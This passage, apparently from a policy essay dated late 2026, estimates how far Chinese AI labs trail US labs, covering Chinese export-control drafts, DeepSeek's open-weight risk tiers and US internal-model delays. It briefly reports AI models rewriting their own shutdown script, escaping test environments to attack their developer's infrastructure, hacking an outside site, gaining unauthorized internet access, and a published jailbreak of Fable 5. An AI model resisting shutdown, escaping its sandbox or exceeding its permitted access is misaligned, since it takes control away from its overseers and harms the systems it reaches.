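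Open-sourcing also qualifies for an automatic licence. The spokesperson said such exports could in most cases go ahead as soon as the company reported them. Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, would be exempt. These concessions are some evidence against the view that the government is hiding its best models. They would let a company publish the weights of a model above every threshold, provided that officials grant the automatic licence as readily as promised.

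The draft's prohibited list would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, models trained on what China classes as core national data, and high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is on the restricted list, which is less strict.

### Which models cross the thresholds?

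According to 荣, a large model counts as restricted if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. A model trained on data that China classes as important, a category below core data, is also restricted.

科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the world's largest open model at release. MiniMax M4 has 2.7 trillion. Both are well above the size limit. The table adds three other models that 荣 discusses, and its parameter count for Qwen 3.8 comes from 钛媒体.

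| Model | Parameters (trillions) | Condition met | Weights | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 | size | public | exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.5 | size | public | exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 | ranking | public | exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | over 2 | size | closed | licence needed to install it abroad |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.7 | size | not yet public | automatic licence to publish |

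The exemption covers only weights that are already public. K3's have been online since July, so a licence would make no difference to them. MiniMax sells access to M4 but has not yet published its weights. Once the catalogue is final, publishing a model like M4 for the first time would count as a technology export and need the automatic licence, so future releases depend on how the ministry handles applications.

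The size condition will catch many models before the compute condition does. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Most large Chinese models are sparse, which means they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters and uses 5% of them at a time, or 100 billion. Training it on 30 trillion tokens takes:

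6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the compute limit, although the model has reached the size limit. A model can therefore exceed two trillion parameters without being at the frontier, so its presence on a list of restricted models would not show that China had secretly caught up.

The ranking condition is the vaguest. 荣 counts DeepSeek V4 Pro among the global top ten, yet CAISI found it about eight months behind the US frontier. Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on which leaderboard officials use and whether they count several models from the same company. Rankings also change quickly, as they did when American labs rapidly overtook Kimi K3.1 Pro.

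Agents have separate thresholds. One covers planning technology that can divide a job into at least 20 linked subtasks with at least 80% accuracy and complete the subtasks with a 90% success rate. Another covers systems that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. An ordinary commercial coding agent could plausibly reach these thresholds, so they may affect more products than the model thresholds do.

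### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The registration covered releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). People outside China had long been using both companies' models, so the registration did not open a new market to either company.

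AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the same event as state approval. "Registration" fits the ministries' text better, since the announcement creates a duty to register but no approval procedure. Approval would imply that officials had examined the models and could have refused. They may well have done so informally, but a social media post is weak evidence of that. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that the account also reassured AI companies that they could carry on selling their products "as usual".

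The registration duty has not stopped companies from releasing strong models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download as the new regime began, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot's open-weight K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's M4 followed within six weeks. MiniMax attributes the wait for M4's weights to its own safety checks. It may also have to register again before publishing them, because a company should normally register each export separately unless it sends several technologies to the same recipient at once.

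The licensing rules were still a proposal on 2 November, when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described them. The comment period closed on 15 November, after which the ministries could finish the catalogue. Until the final version takes effect, a company that wants to export a restricted model has to register but doesn't need one of the new licences.

### Filing rules for AI services inside China

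Unlike export rules, the older Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services can delay a launch inside China. They have been in force since August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the internet regulator. In practice, this applies to every major chatbot. Much of the review concerns political content and other forbidden material, which has little to do with how capable a model is.

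Such a review can take months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, but only selected testers and companies could use it until the end of August, when Baidu opened it to the general public after the authorities had approved it. But this was an extreme case, because the government was still writing the rules while Baidu waited.

The leading labs now release new models much faster. Alibaba, for example, made Qwen4-Max available to everyone less than two months after saying that Qwen4 was still in training. In that time, it had to finish training, run its own tests and complete any wait for regulators. A company could also start the paperwork before training ends. Domestic review therefore probably adds weeks at most to an established lab's launch, though it could take longer for a start-up with its first public service.

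The measures also don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab could therefore publish weights for researchers or sell access to foreigners while it waited for permission to launch a Chinese app. Foreign testers could then score the model before ordinary Chinese users had it.

Experts disagree about whether regulators can use these rules to block dangerous models. Trivium China wrote in July that no existing mechanism gave regulators a standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it. In August, Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) took the opposite view. Both can be partly right. The internet regulator can delay a public chatbot by not acting on its filing, but the filing rules offer no regular procedure for stopping a lab from publishing the weights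 of a model that is too good at hacking.

### What kinds of withholding could these rules cause?

The most likely effect of the export rules is to keep model weights from foreign customers. A Chinese company with a closed model would need a licence to install it in a foreign bank's data centre, for example, and officials could refuse. The bank and foreign evaluators could still use the model through an API, so the release gap would stay the same.

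If more of the best Chinese models were closed, though, evaluators' estimates of the Chinese lag would become less reliable, even if Beijing hid nothing. When CAISI has a model's weights, it can run private tests on its own computers. With only API access, it has to send the test questions to the provider's servers, where the developer could record them and use them in training. The provider may also limit which tests are possible, as happened with K3.

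The cyber rules could encourage companies to weaken their models before release. The draft doesn't specify how officials will classify general models. If they treat a general model that writes attack code as "malicious-code generation technology", a lab could avoid the ban by removing that ability from the published weights. Hacking tests of the published model would then understate the abilities of the lab's internal models. Moonshot had its own safety reasons for removing security training from K3.1 Pro, so that model doesn't prove that the rules have this effect.

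Models built for the state are harder to assess because nothing requires their developers to show them to anyone. The draft bans the export of defence agents and models trained on core national data. Such systems surely exist or soon will. But Cheung and Wang observe that open weights already let government, financial and military users run models offline and fine-tune them on classified data. A secret military model made this way would contain information that the public model it came from lacks, but its general ability would probably be similar. A hidden frontier model would require a separate training run on the scale of the US leaders', which would use a large share of China's scarce chips.

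A ban on releasing a finished model to anyone would be a different kind of measure, and there is no public record of one. This is only modest evidence against such a ban, because Beijing could order one in secret. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. But an order to several large companies would probably have leaked, since three people told Reuters about the summer talks within about a month, while officials were still discussing options. An order to a single lab would be easier to keep secret.

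Alibaba and Z.ai both attended the talks and kept releasing new flagship models afterwards, which is further evidence against a general ban. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max four weeks after the Reuters report and Qwen4-Max in November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 in the autumn.

State rules therefore probably account for zero to one month of the current release gap, which is about six months. The upper end allows for slow domestic filing and some caution by companies unsure about the new export rules.

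### Will Beijing close its open models?

Observers have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would eventually force its labs to close their models. The disagreement is mainly about what would make officials act. Webster thinks political dissent is an unlikely trigger, because Chinese platforms identify and monitor their users and the strongest models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. Dissidents who ran such a model would still have to spread their messages through networks that the state watches. He worries more that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead officials to impose controls, but he takes the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 as proof that they still considered the risk acceptable.

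Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system with open weights as the norm, because openness serves several of Beijing's aims. Developers around the world improve Chinese models at no cost to China, which partly offsets its shortage of computing power. Domestic chipmakers can optimise their hardware for models whose weights they have. Chinese users also avoid depending on a foreign provider that could cut them off.

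A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a more practical reason. Few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the only country that does, the United States, already has better models. If officials think the same way, their tolerance of publication depends on Chinese models being behind. As those models approach the frontier, publishing them would give American attackers something new, and officials would have more reason to keep them closed. Beijing let labs publish strong models in 2026, which is mild evidence that it believed the labs were behind.

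Others expect tighter control. The Trivium China Podcast said in July that Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad, just as Washington was moving to restrict their entry into the US. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed a model as capable as K3 to have open weights. 钛媒体 argued that models with ten trillion parameters are bound to end up "in a cage". Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it advised against taking future releases for granted.

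GLM-5.3 was an early test of these predictions. Trivium China had warned that an open-weight model in the class of Mythos would let American groups without access to the best US models attack China. Anthropic's tests had shown that GLM-5.3 came close to being such a model. Beijing let the weights circulate, and the rules it drafted in October would exempt them as technology already in the public domain. Officials evidently did not think a model should be closed in October just because it could hack about as well as the best US models could in April.

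They could decide differently about a stronger model. Under the draft, the ministry could easily stop granting automatic licences for open weights above a certain capability level while leaving API access alone. Comparisons that count only open models would then exaggerate the Chinese lag. Beijing would also have to end the API exemption to hide progress from foreign testers, and would lose much of the foreign business that the October rules protect.

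## What have Chinese companies held back by their own choice?

Chinese companies have held back model weights and hacking abilities, but there is little sign that they hold back whole models for long. DeepSeek has set conditions for publishing its most capable weights, MiniMax kept some abilities out of the public version of M4, and Alibaba has kept its newest flagship closed. All three let outsiders use their flagships online, so these choices affect hacking tests and comparisons of open models much more than they affect the release gap. The measurable delays last from days to a few weeks. Many competing companies would have to give up customers and publicity at the same time to hide a higher level of capability for longer.

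### DeepSeek's risk policy

In an earlier explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek said it published "all model weights" under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and modify them. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of a new risk policy on its website. The policy repeats the commitment to open weights but attaches conditions.

DeepSeek assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. For each one, it asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the risk acceptable, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on how people get the model. DeepSeek can filter requests to its website and API, but the filters don't come with downloaded weights. It therefore turns the filters off when testing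 any model it plans to open, and it approves the online service and the weights separately.

In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models available through an API, and uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk, regardless of the model's overall ranking.

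| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open model | routine safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open model, below the leading closed models | analysis of red lines, protective measures, test without filters, committee approval |
| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

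Suppose the strongest open model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 70. A DeepSeek model that solves 35 is in L1, so the company can put it online and publish its weights after a routine assessment.

A model that solves 55 is in L2. DeepSeek can offer it online if that service passes its own assessment. Before publishing the weights, the company has to analyse how close the model comes to the red lines and add protections, preferably ones that still work after a download. It also has to test the model without filters, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee.

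A model that solves 75 is rated L3. DeepSeek keeps its weights closed unless it can document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines. One L3 rating triggers this rule, even if the model is rated L1 for the other three risks. Real decisions would be less mechanical than this example, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits.

The tiers change as competitors release new models, but the red lines stay fixed. DeepSeek takes the red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers where a model runs, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

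Under the L3 rule, DeepSeek would start withholding its weights just as it caught up with the best US models on sale. The rule can't explain the gap measured in 2026, because DeepSeek published the policy only in December and the best Chinese models were still months behind in outside tests of hacking. In future, though, a comparison of open models could show a gap that DeepSeek had already closed. The rule might only delay the release of weights, since an L3 model would fall to L2 once a US lab released something better.

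Outsiders would find it hard to check whether DeepSeek follows the policy. The company doesn't promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin. Its committee has at least seven members from its own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, though it can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by 4 December, though users had saved copies. The company may have been correcting or reconsidering it, so its status is uncertain.

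### What MiniMax kept out of M4

MiniMax has restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a limited number of research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). This report in the state-run Global Times is better evidence for the restriction than the directory entry that first described a separate Cyber edition.

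MiniMax says the full M4 model broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It says M4 also linked several flaws to escape its test environment, gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company says it strengthened its internal security as a result.

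MiniMax had published similar encryption results on 20 November, 13 days before it released M4. It attributed them to an "internal-only research model", which it called MIM. The tests came from CryptanalysisBench, a collection of schemes submitted to standards contests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MiniMax used the part of the collection that contains 135 schemes with no known practical attack, and it describes these successes among others:

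- Waterfall-256 is a hash function, which turns any message into a short fingerprint. MIM found different messages with the same fingerprint in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core.
- LOCKER is a scheme for exchanging secret keys. MIM cut the memory needed for one step of the attack from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, a factor of about 700 million, and recovered the shared secret in two seconds.
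- DRS is a digital signature scheme. Its official code contained one "&" where there should have been two, and MIM used this mistake to forge signatures.

These results are more convincing than most launch claims because an attack program either recovers the secret or fails. But most of the schemes were contest entries that never became standards, and a bug in the sample code, as with DRS, doesn't break the mathematics behind a scheme. The results don't show that MIM could break the encryption that banks use, or how it compares with the best US models.

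MIM is the clearest public example of a Chinese internal model, so it matters whether it was more capable than M4. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) treats the two as separate models. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report in which MiniMax's head of AI safety says an M4 model broke several algorithms submitted to NIST. The second account fits better with MiniMax's statement that M4 is the most intelligent model it has trained. MIM was therefore probably an early or unrestricted version of M4, though it could also have been one of the specialist models MiniMax trained in 28 domains and then merged.

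If so, MiniMax held back certain dangerous abilities, and the public model shows its general level of capability. Government testers in the United States and Britain would still underestimate M4's hacking ability, by an unknown amount, because only Chinese institutions can apply for the full version. Moonshot's removal of hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro set it back by very roughly two and a half months of progress, and the effect of M4's restrictions could be larger or smaller.

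*China won’t stop its AI from going global* reported that in October MiniMax completed the state registration for releasing models openly. This suggests that the company itself chose the limits on M4, though officials could have advised it privately.

### Other restrictions and closed flagships

Alibaba and Tencent have also said that they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to make open weights safer, according to 观察者网. Ma lists Moonshot among the companies that have reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse. Moonshot has given the most detail, publishing scores for K3.1 Pro with and without security training. The general statements from Alibaba and Tencent show that the practice is spreading, but not how much stronger either company's internal models are.

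Chinese models became much better at hacking during the second half of 2026, which made releasing open weights riskier. This gave every company the same reason to act at about the same time, so similar announcements within a few weeks of each other aren't strong evidence of a joint plan.

Some companies keep their flagship models completely closed for commercial reasons. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any cloud provider can run the model and undercut the developer's price. Alibaba avoids this competition by keeping Qwen4-Max closed, but it publishes smaller models from the same family. On 4 December, for example, it published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a TechNode headline displayed beside *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). As its name indicates, the model has 35 billion parameters, about 1% as many as Qwen3.8-Max.

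Chinese companies have kept flagship models closed before. Baidu has not released the weights of ERNIE 5.0. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, also closed, was the top Chinese entry on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. Thousands of people could still compare it with American models, so withholding the weights didn't hide how capable it was.

### How late are the weights?

In spring 2026, several labs delayed releasing the weights of new models at the same time. *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026), a short article on an AI news site, listed six models whose weights were still unpublished in early April. The models came from MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and the MiMo team. The labs all said they were still refining the models and would release the weights later. The article suggested three explanations: pressure from regulators, a commercial decision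 to stop giving research away, or coordination between the companies.

The table compares three of those models with later flagships.

| Model | First public use | Weights published | Wait for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | spring 2026 | not before early April | unclear |
| MiniMax M2.7 | spring 2026 | not before early April | unclear |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | not before early April | unclear |
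| DeepSeek V4 | late April 2026 | late April 2026 | days at most |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December 2026 | not by 8 December | at least 5 days |

DeepSeek released V4 within weeks, so there was no general halt to open weights. Z.ai then released the weights of GLM-5.2, and Moonshot released those of K3, which would be hard to explain if regulators or the companies themselves had imposed a lasting ban in the spring. A temporary instruction remains possible, but the labs could also have been finishing and checking their models, as they said.

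Releasing a model's weights late has little effect on the release gap, because the gap ends when outsiders can first use the model. K3's lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 5.1 months, counted to 16 July. If Epoch had counted to the release of the weights, the lag would have been about 5.5 months.

Testing is harder without the weights, but a lab can't sell a frontier model to the public and keep its general ability secret.

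Companies could hide capability during an earlier delay, between the end of training and the first public use. Two cases give a rough idea of its length. Alibaba held Qwen4-Max for less than two months if it was still training the model on 22 September. If MIM was a version of M4, MiniMax had a working model at least 13 days before the launch, and probably several weeks before, since the researchers needed time to develop and check dozens of attacks.

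A typical delay of two weeks to two months, including ordinary testing, therefore seems plausible for the large Chinese labs.

### Why would a company show or hide its best model?

Competition is the strongest reason for a lab to release its best model. A lab that keeps that model private loses customers to any rival with a better public one, and the number of rivals is growing. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) describes three large companies from other parts of the tech industry that have started developing their own models, and compares their entry to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building language models from scratch.

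Low prices also push Chinese companies to release their best models. A company that earns little from each request needs many users, and it can charge more only if its model is clearly better than cheap alternatives. Holding back the best model would also waste much of the money spent on training it, which matters most to companies that are short of chips.

Investors want to see progress too. MiniMax and Alibaba are publicly traded, so releasing a model that matched the US frontier could raise their share prices. DeepSeek isn't listed, but it has been raising very large sums. A private company could show investors a secret model under a confidentiality agreement, though it would have to trust every investor who saw the model not to talk about it. Fundraising is therefore a weaker reason for public release than competition for customers.

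Companies also have good reasons to hold models back. MiniMax says that M4 attacked the company's own systems, and a developer who publishes such a model can't withdraw it if criminals start using it. Secrecy can also protect a lead, because competitors can study published weights and distil a model available only through an API. A lab that expected AI to speed up its own research might earn more from a few months of private use than from early sales.

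Fear of sanctions could also make a company cautious about releasing its best model. US agencies have accused six Chinese developers of copying American models, and a release close to the US frontier would attract more attention from the officials who control access to chips. A lab that depends on rented Nvidia hardware might prefer to look less capable than it is.

The companies' public behaviour suggests that the reasons to release usually outweigh the reasons to withhold. MiniMax, one of the six accused companies, advertised its internal model's attacks on encryption before M4 went on sale. It also claimed that M4 on a Huawei chip has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. A company trying to avoid the US government's attention would be unlikely to publicise either result.

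A company can also address most of its reasons for caution without hiding a whole model. It can keep the weights closed to protect its commercial lead, or remove hacking skills to reduce the danger to the public. In both cases it can still sell the rest of the model's abilities and earn good benchmark scores.

### Could many labs hide their progress together?

A single lab can keep a strong model secret only until a rival releases an equal one. A large lead over the public models stays hidden only if every lab able to reach the higher level keeps its models secret.

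The more labs that could release a model at the hidden level, the less likely it is that all of them hold back. Suppose that three labs could, and that each has a 90% chance of holding back in any three-month period. If they decide independently, the chance that all three hold back is 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) for one period and 28% for a full year. With ten labs, those chances fall to 35% and about 1%.

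The labs' decisions aren't really independent, and rivalry would make a secret agreement to withhold models harder to keep. If the others held back, a lab that broke the agreement would have the best public model in China and get the customers who want it. The labs also couldn't easily tell whether a competitor was cheating until it released a model, and new companies could enter the market without having agreed to anything.

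DeepSeek's policy could make joint restraint even harder to maintain. Its L2 tier starts at the level of the strongest open model, so when Moonshot publishes a stronger one, a DeepSeek model that was in L2 may fall to L1. DeepSeek could then publish that model's weights with fewer checks. If other labs adopted similar rules, each company that published a stronger model would make it easier for the rest to publish theirs.

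The rule also works in the other direction. If every lab stopped publishing its best weights, the strongest open model would stay the same while new models improved. More new models would then reach L2 or L3, which would give the labs more reason to keep them closed. Several companies could therefore end up withholding weights without agreeing to. They would still compete for customers through their APIs, where outsiders could see how good the models were.

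Chinese labs could most easily hide stronger models together if only two or three of them were able to build such models. The chip shortage makes that more plausible, and Alibaba and ByteDance are the most likely candidates. But they compete with each other, and Alibaba has kept releasing new flagships, so keeping the models secret for long would probably require a government order with penalties for breaking it.

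## How much do US companies hold back?

US companies have recently held new models for roughly one to three and a half months before the public could use anything as good. Chinese companies probably wait a little less, so comparing released models makes the Chinese lag look slightly shorter than it is. For example, if US companies wait two months and Chinese companies wait one, a six-month gap between releases means a seven-month lag in capability. The US delay may now be growing. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had models much stronger than the ones they were selling, and many of their employees doubted that the companies could release them safely.

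### Anthropic's Mythos models

Claude Mythos Preview is the case with the clearest dates. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, the same month the company released Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not put it on sale because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and the company feared that attackers would use it. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 vetted partners, for defensive security work.

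Anthropic released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 blocks risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Fable 5 came out 105 days after the first known internal use of Mythos Preview.

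For US labs as a group, the delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. The Pro version scored nearly 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. By that measure, US labs kept this level of general ability from the public for two months. But GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at building attacks.

The hacking abilities that labs offer the public can also be far weaker than the ones they have. In mid-August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Anthropic has not offered that ability to the general public, so Z.ai would have looked ahead to anyone comparing what ordinary users could get from the two companies. But Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in February, up to six months before Z.ai reached a similar level.

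### Government intervention and review

Fable 5 was online for three days before the US government intervened. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that on 10 June, someone published a technique on X that allegedly bypassed the model's safeguards. On 12 June, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

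Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government relaxed the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and customers regained access on 1 July, after 19 days without it. The interruption doesn't affect the release gap, which is measured from 9 June, when outsiders could first use the model.

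The government also delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. In late June, OpenAI gave the model only to a few approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available on 9 July, about two weeks later.

The White House has since created a voluntary review, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Companies can submit closed models before release, and the government examines them under security terms both sides agree on. The framework doesn't restrict open models after release, and it wasn't meant for Chinese labs. One source said companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

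The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check how long a review may last or what happens if officials object to a release. A review that runs alongside the company's own safety tests might add no delay. Judging by GPT-5.6, a two-week delay is possible, though OpenAI restricted that model before the framework existed.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also wants the law to allow blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds when safety has not kept pace. If Congress passed such a law, the US release delay would probably grow.

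### OpenAI's models and the autumn's discoveries

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first run the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Staff then use it internally while the company tests its alignment and monitors what it does. Outside customers get access last, with extra protection against misuse.

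Problems in the second stage can delay a release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which a limited number of staff had been using. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least two weeks before releasing it in early September. On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the unreleased model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The actual delay was longer than the time between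 the first post and the release, because OpenAI had to test the model before reporting the results.

The models behind the autumn's mathematical results are harder to date. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. On 5 December, the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

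Neither company has said when its staff first used these models or when customers will get them. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. The proofs support that claim, at least in mathematics, though employees can overrate their own company's work. Some people in the field want to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently.

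### Do internal models run four to six months ahead?

A common claim is that US companies hold back models they have already trained. A wiki page, *Are Chinese AI models actually catching up?*, attributes this claim to the commentator Nate B Jones. He argues that journalists compare brand-new Chinese models with American ones that have been on sale for months, and overlook what US labs have trained since.

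The dates support a delay of that length for older models better than for recent ones:

| Model | First known internal date | First public access | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about August 2022 | March 2023 | 6–7 |
| o1 | by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | at least three weeks before release | August 2025 | at least 0.7 |
| Mythos Preview, or a model as good | 24 February 2026 | late April to 9 June 2026 | 2–3.5 |
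| GPT-5.6 | late June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | at least 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by 18 August 2026 | early September 2026 | at least 0.5 |
| Models behind the autumn proofs | by November 2026 | not by early December | unknown |

Delaney and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck counts about seven months from the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to GPT-4's release. He also gives a figure of ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He thinks competition has since forced companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them.

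Buck guesses that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His guess, made before the autumn's discoveries, covers knowledge of safety methods and training secrets as well as new models. He thinks insiders learn about capabilities only slightly earlier than everyone else.

Several delays in the table are minimums. GPT-5's delay is listed as three weeks because the outside evaluator METR had the model for that long before release, but OpenAI may well have had it for much longer. The typical delay in 2026 could therefore be four months, though the one case with a known starting date suggests it is shorter. For models released up to September 2026, a reasonable estimate is two months, with a range of one to three and a half months.

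The claim may still be right if "months ahead" refers to progress rather than waiting time. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation. If progress doubled in speed, a model that a lab held for two months would be ahead of the public ones by as much as four months of progress at the old rate. An employee could fairly call that four months ahead, but calculating the capability lag requires the time the lab held the model, which is two months.

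Some internal models may never reach the public in full. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house, while a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought a lab would keep a large model in-house because it was expensive to run and easy for rivals to distil, and would then distil it into cheaper models for customers. The release date of a cheaper model would not reliably indicate when the lab built the stronger one.

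### How the US delay changes the estimated lag

The capability lag in the table is the six-month release gap plus the US delay, minus a Chinese delay of two weeks to two months.

| Case | US delay (months) | Chinese delay (months) | Capability lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short US delay, long Chinese delay | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Most likely | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Long US delay, short Chinese delay | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
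| Middle of the four-to-six-month claim | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The release gap is also uncertain. If it is anywhere from five to eight months, the first three cases together allow a lag of four to 11 months. In most combinations, the Chinese labs are further behind than their releases suggest. This is compatible with Amodei's statement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

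These estimates cover only capability levels that public models from both countries have already reached. If US labs kept their newest models private for much longer, public releases could make the wrong country appear to lead. Suppose a US lab reaches some level in December 2026 but doesn't release the model until October 2027, while a Chinese lab reaches the same level in July 2027 and releases its model in August. China would appear to be two months ahead, although it reached that level seven months after the US.

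A longer US delay would also slow the Chinese labs, because they would have to wait longer to distil each new model.

### Pauses that shorten the US lead

When a US lab pauses training, it reaches the next level of capability later, which shortens its real lead over Chinese labs. Delaying the release of a finished model only hides part of that lead.

Both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused some work in 2026. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

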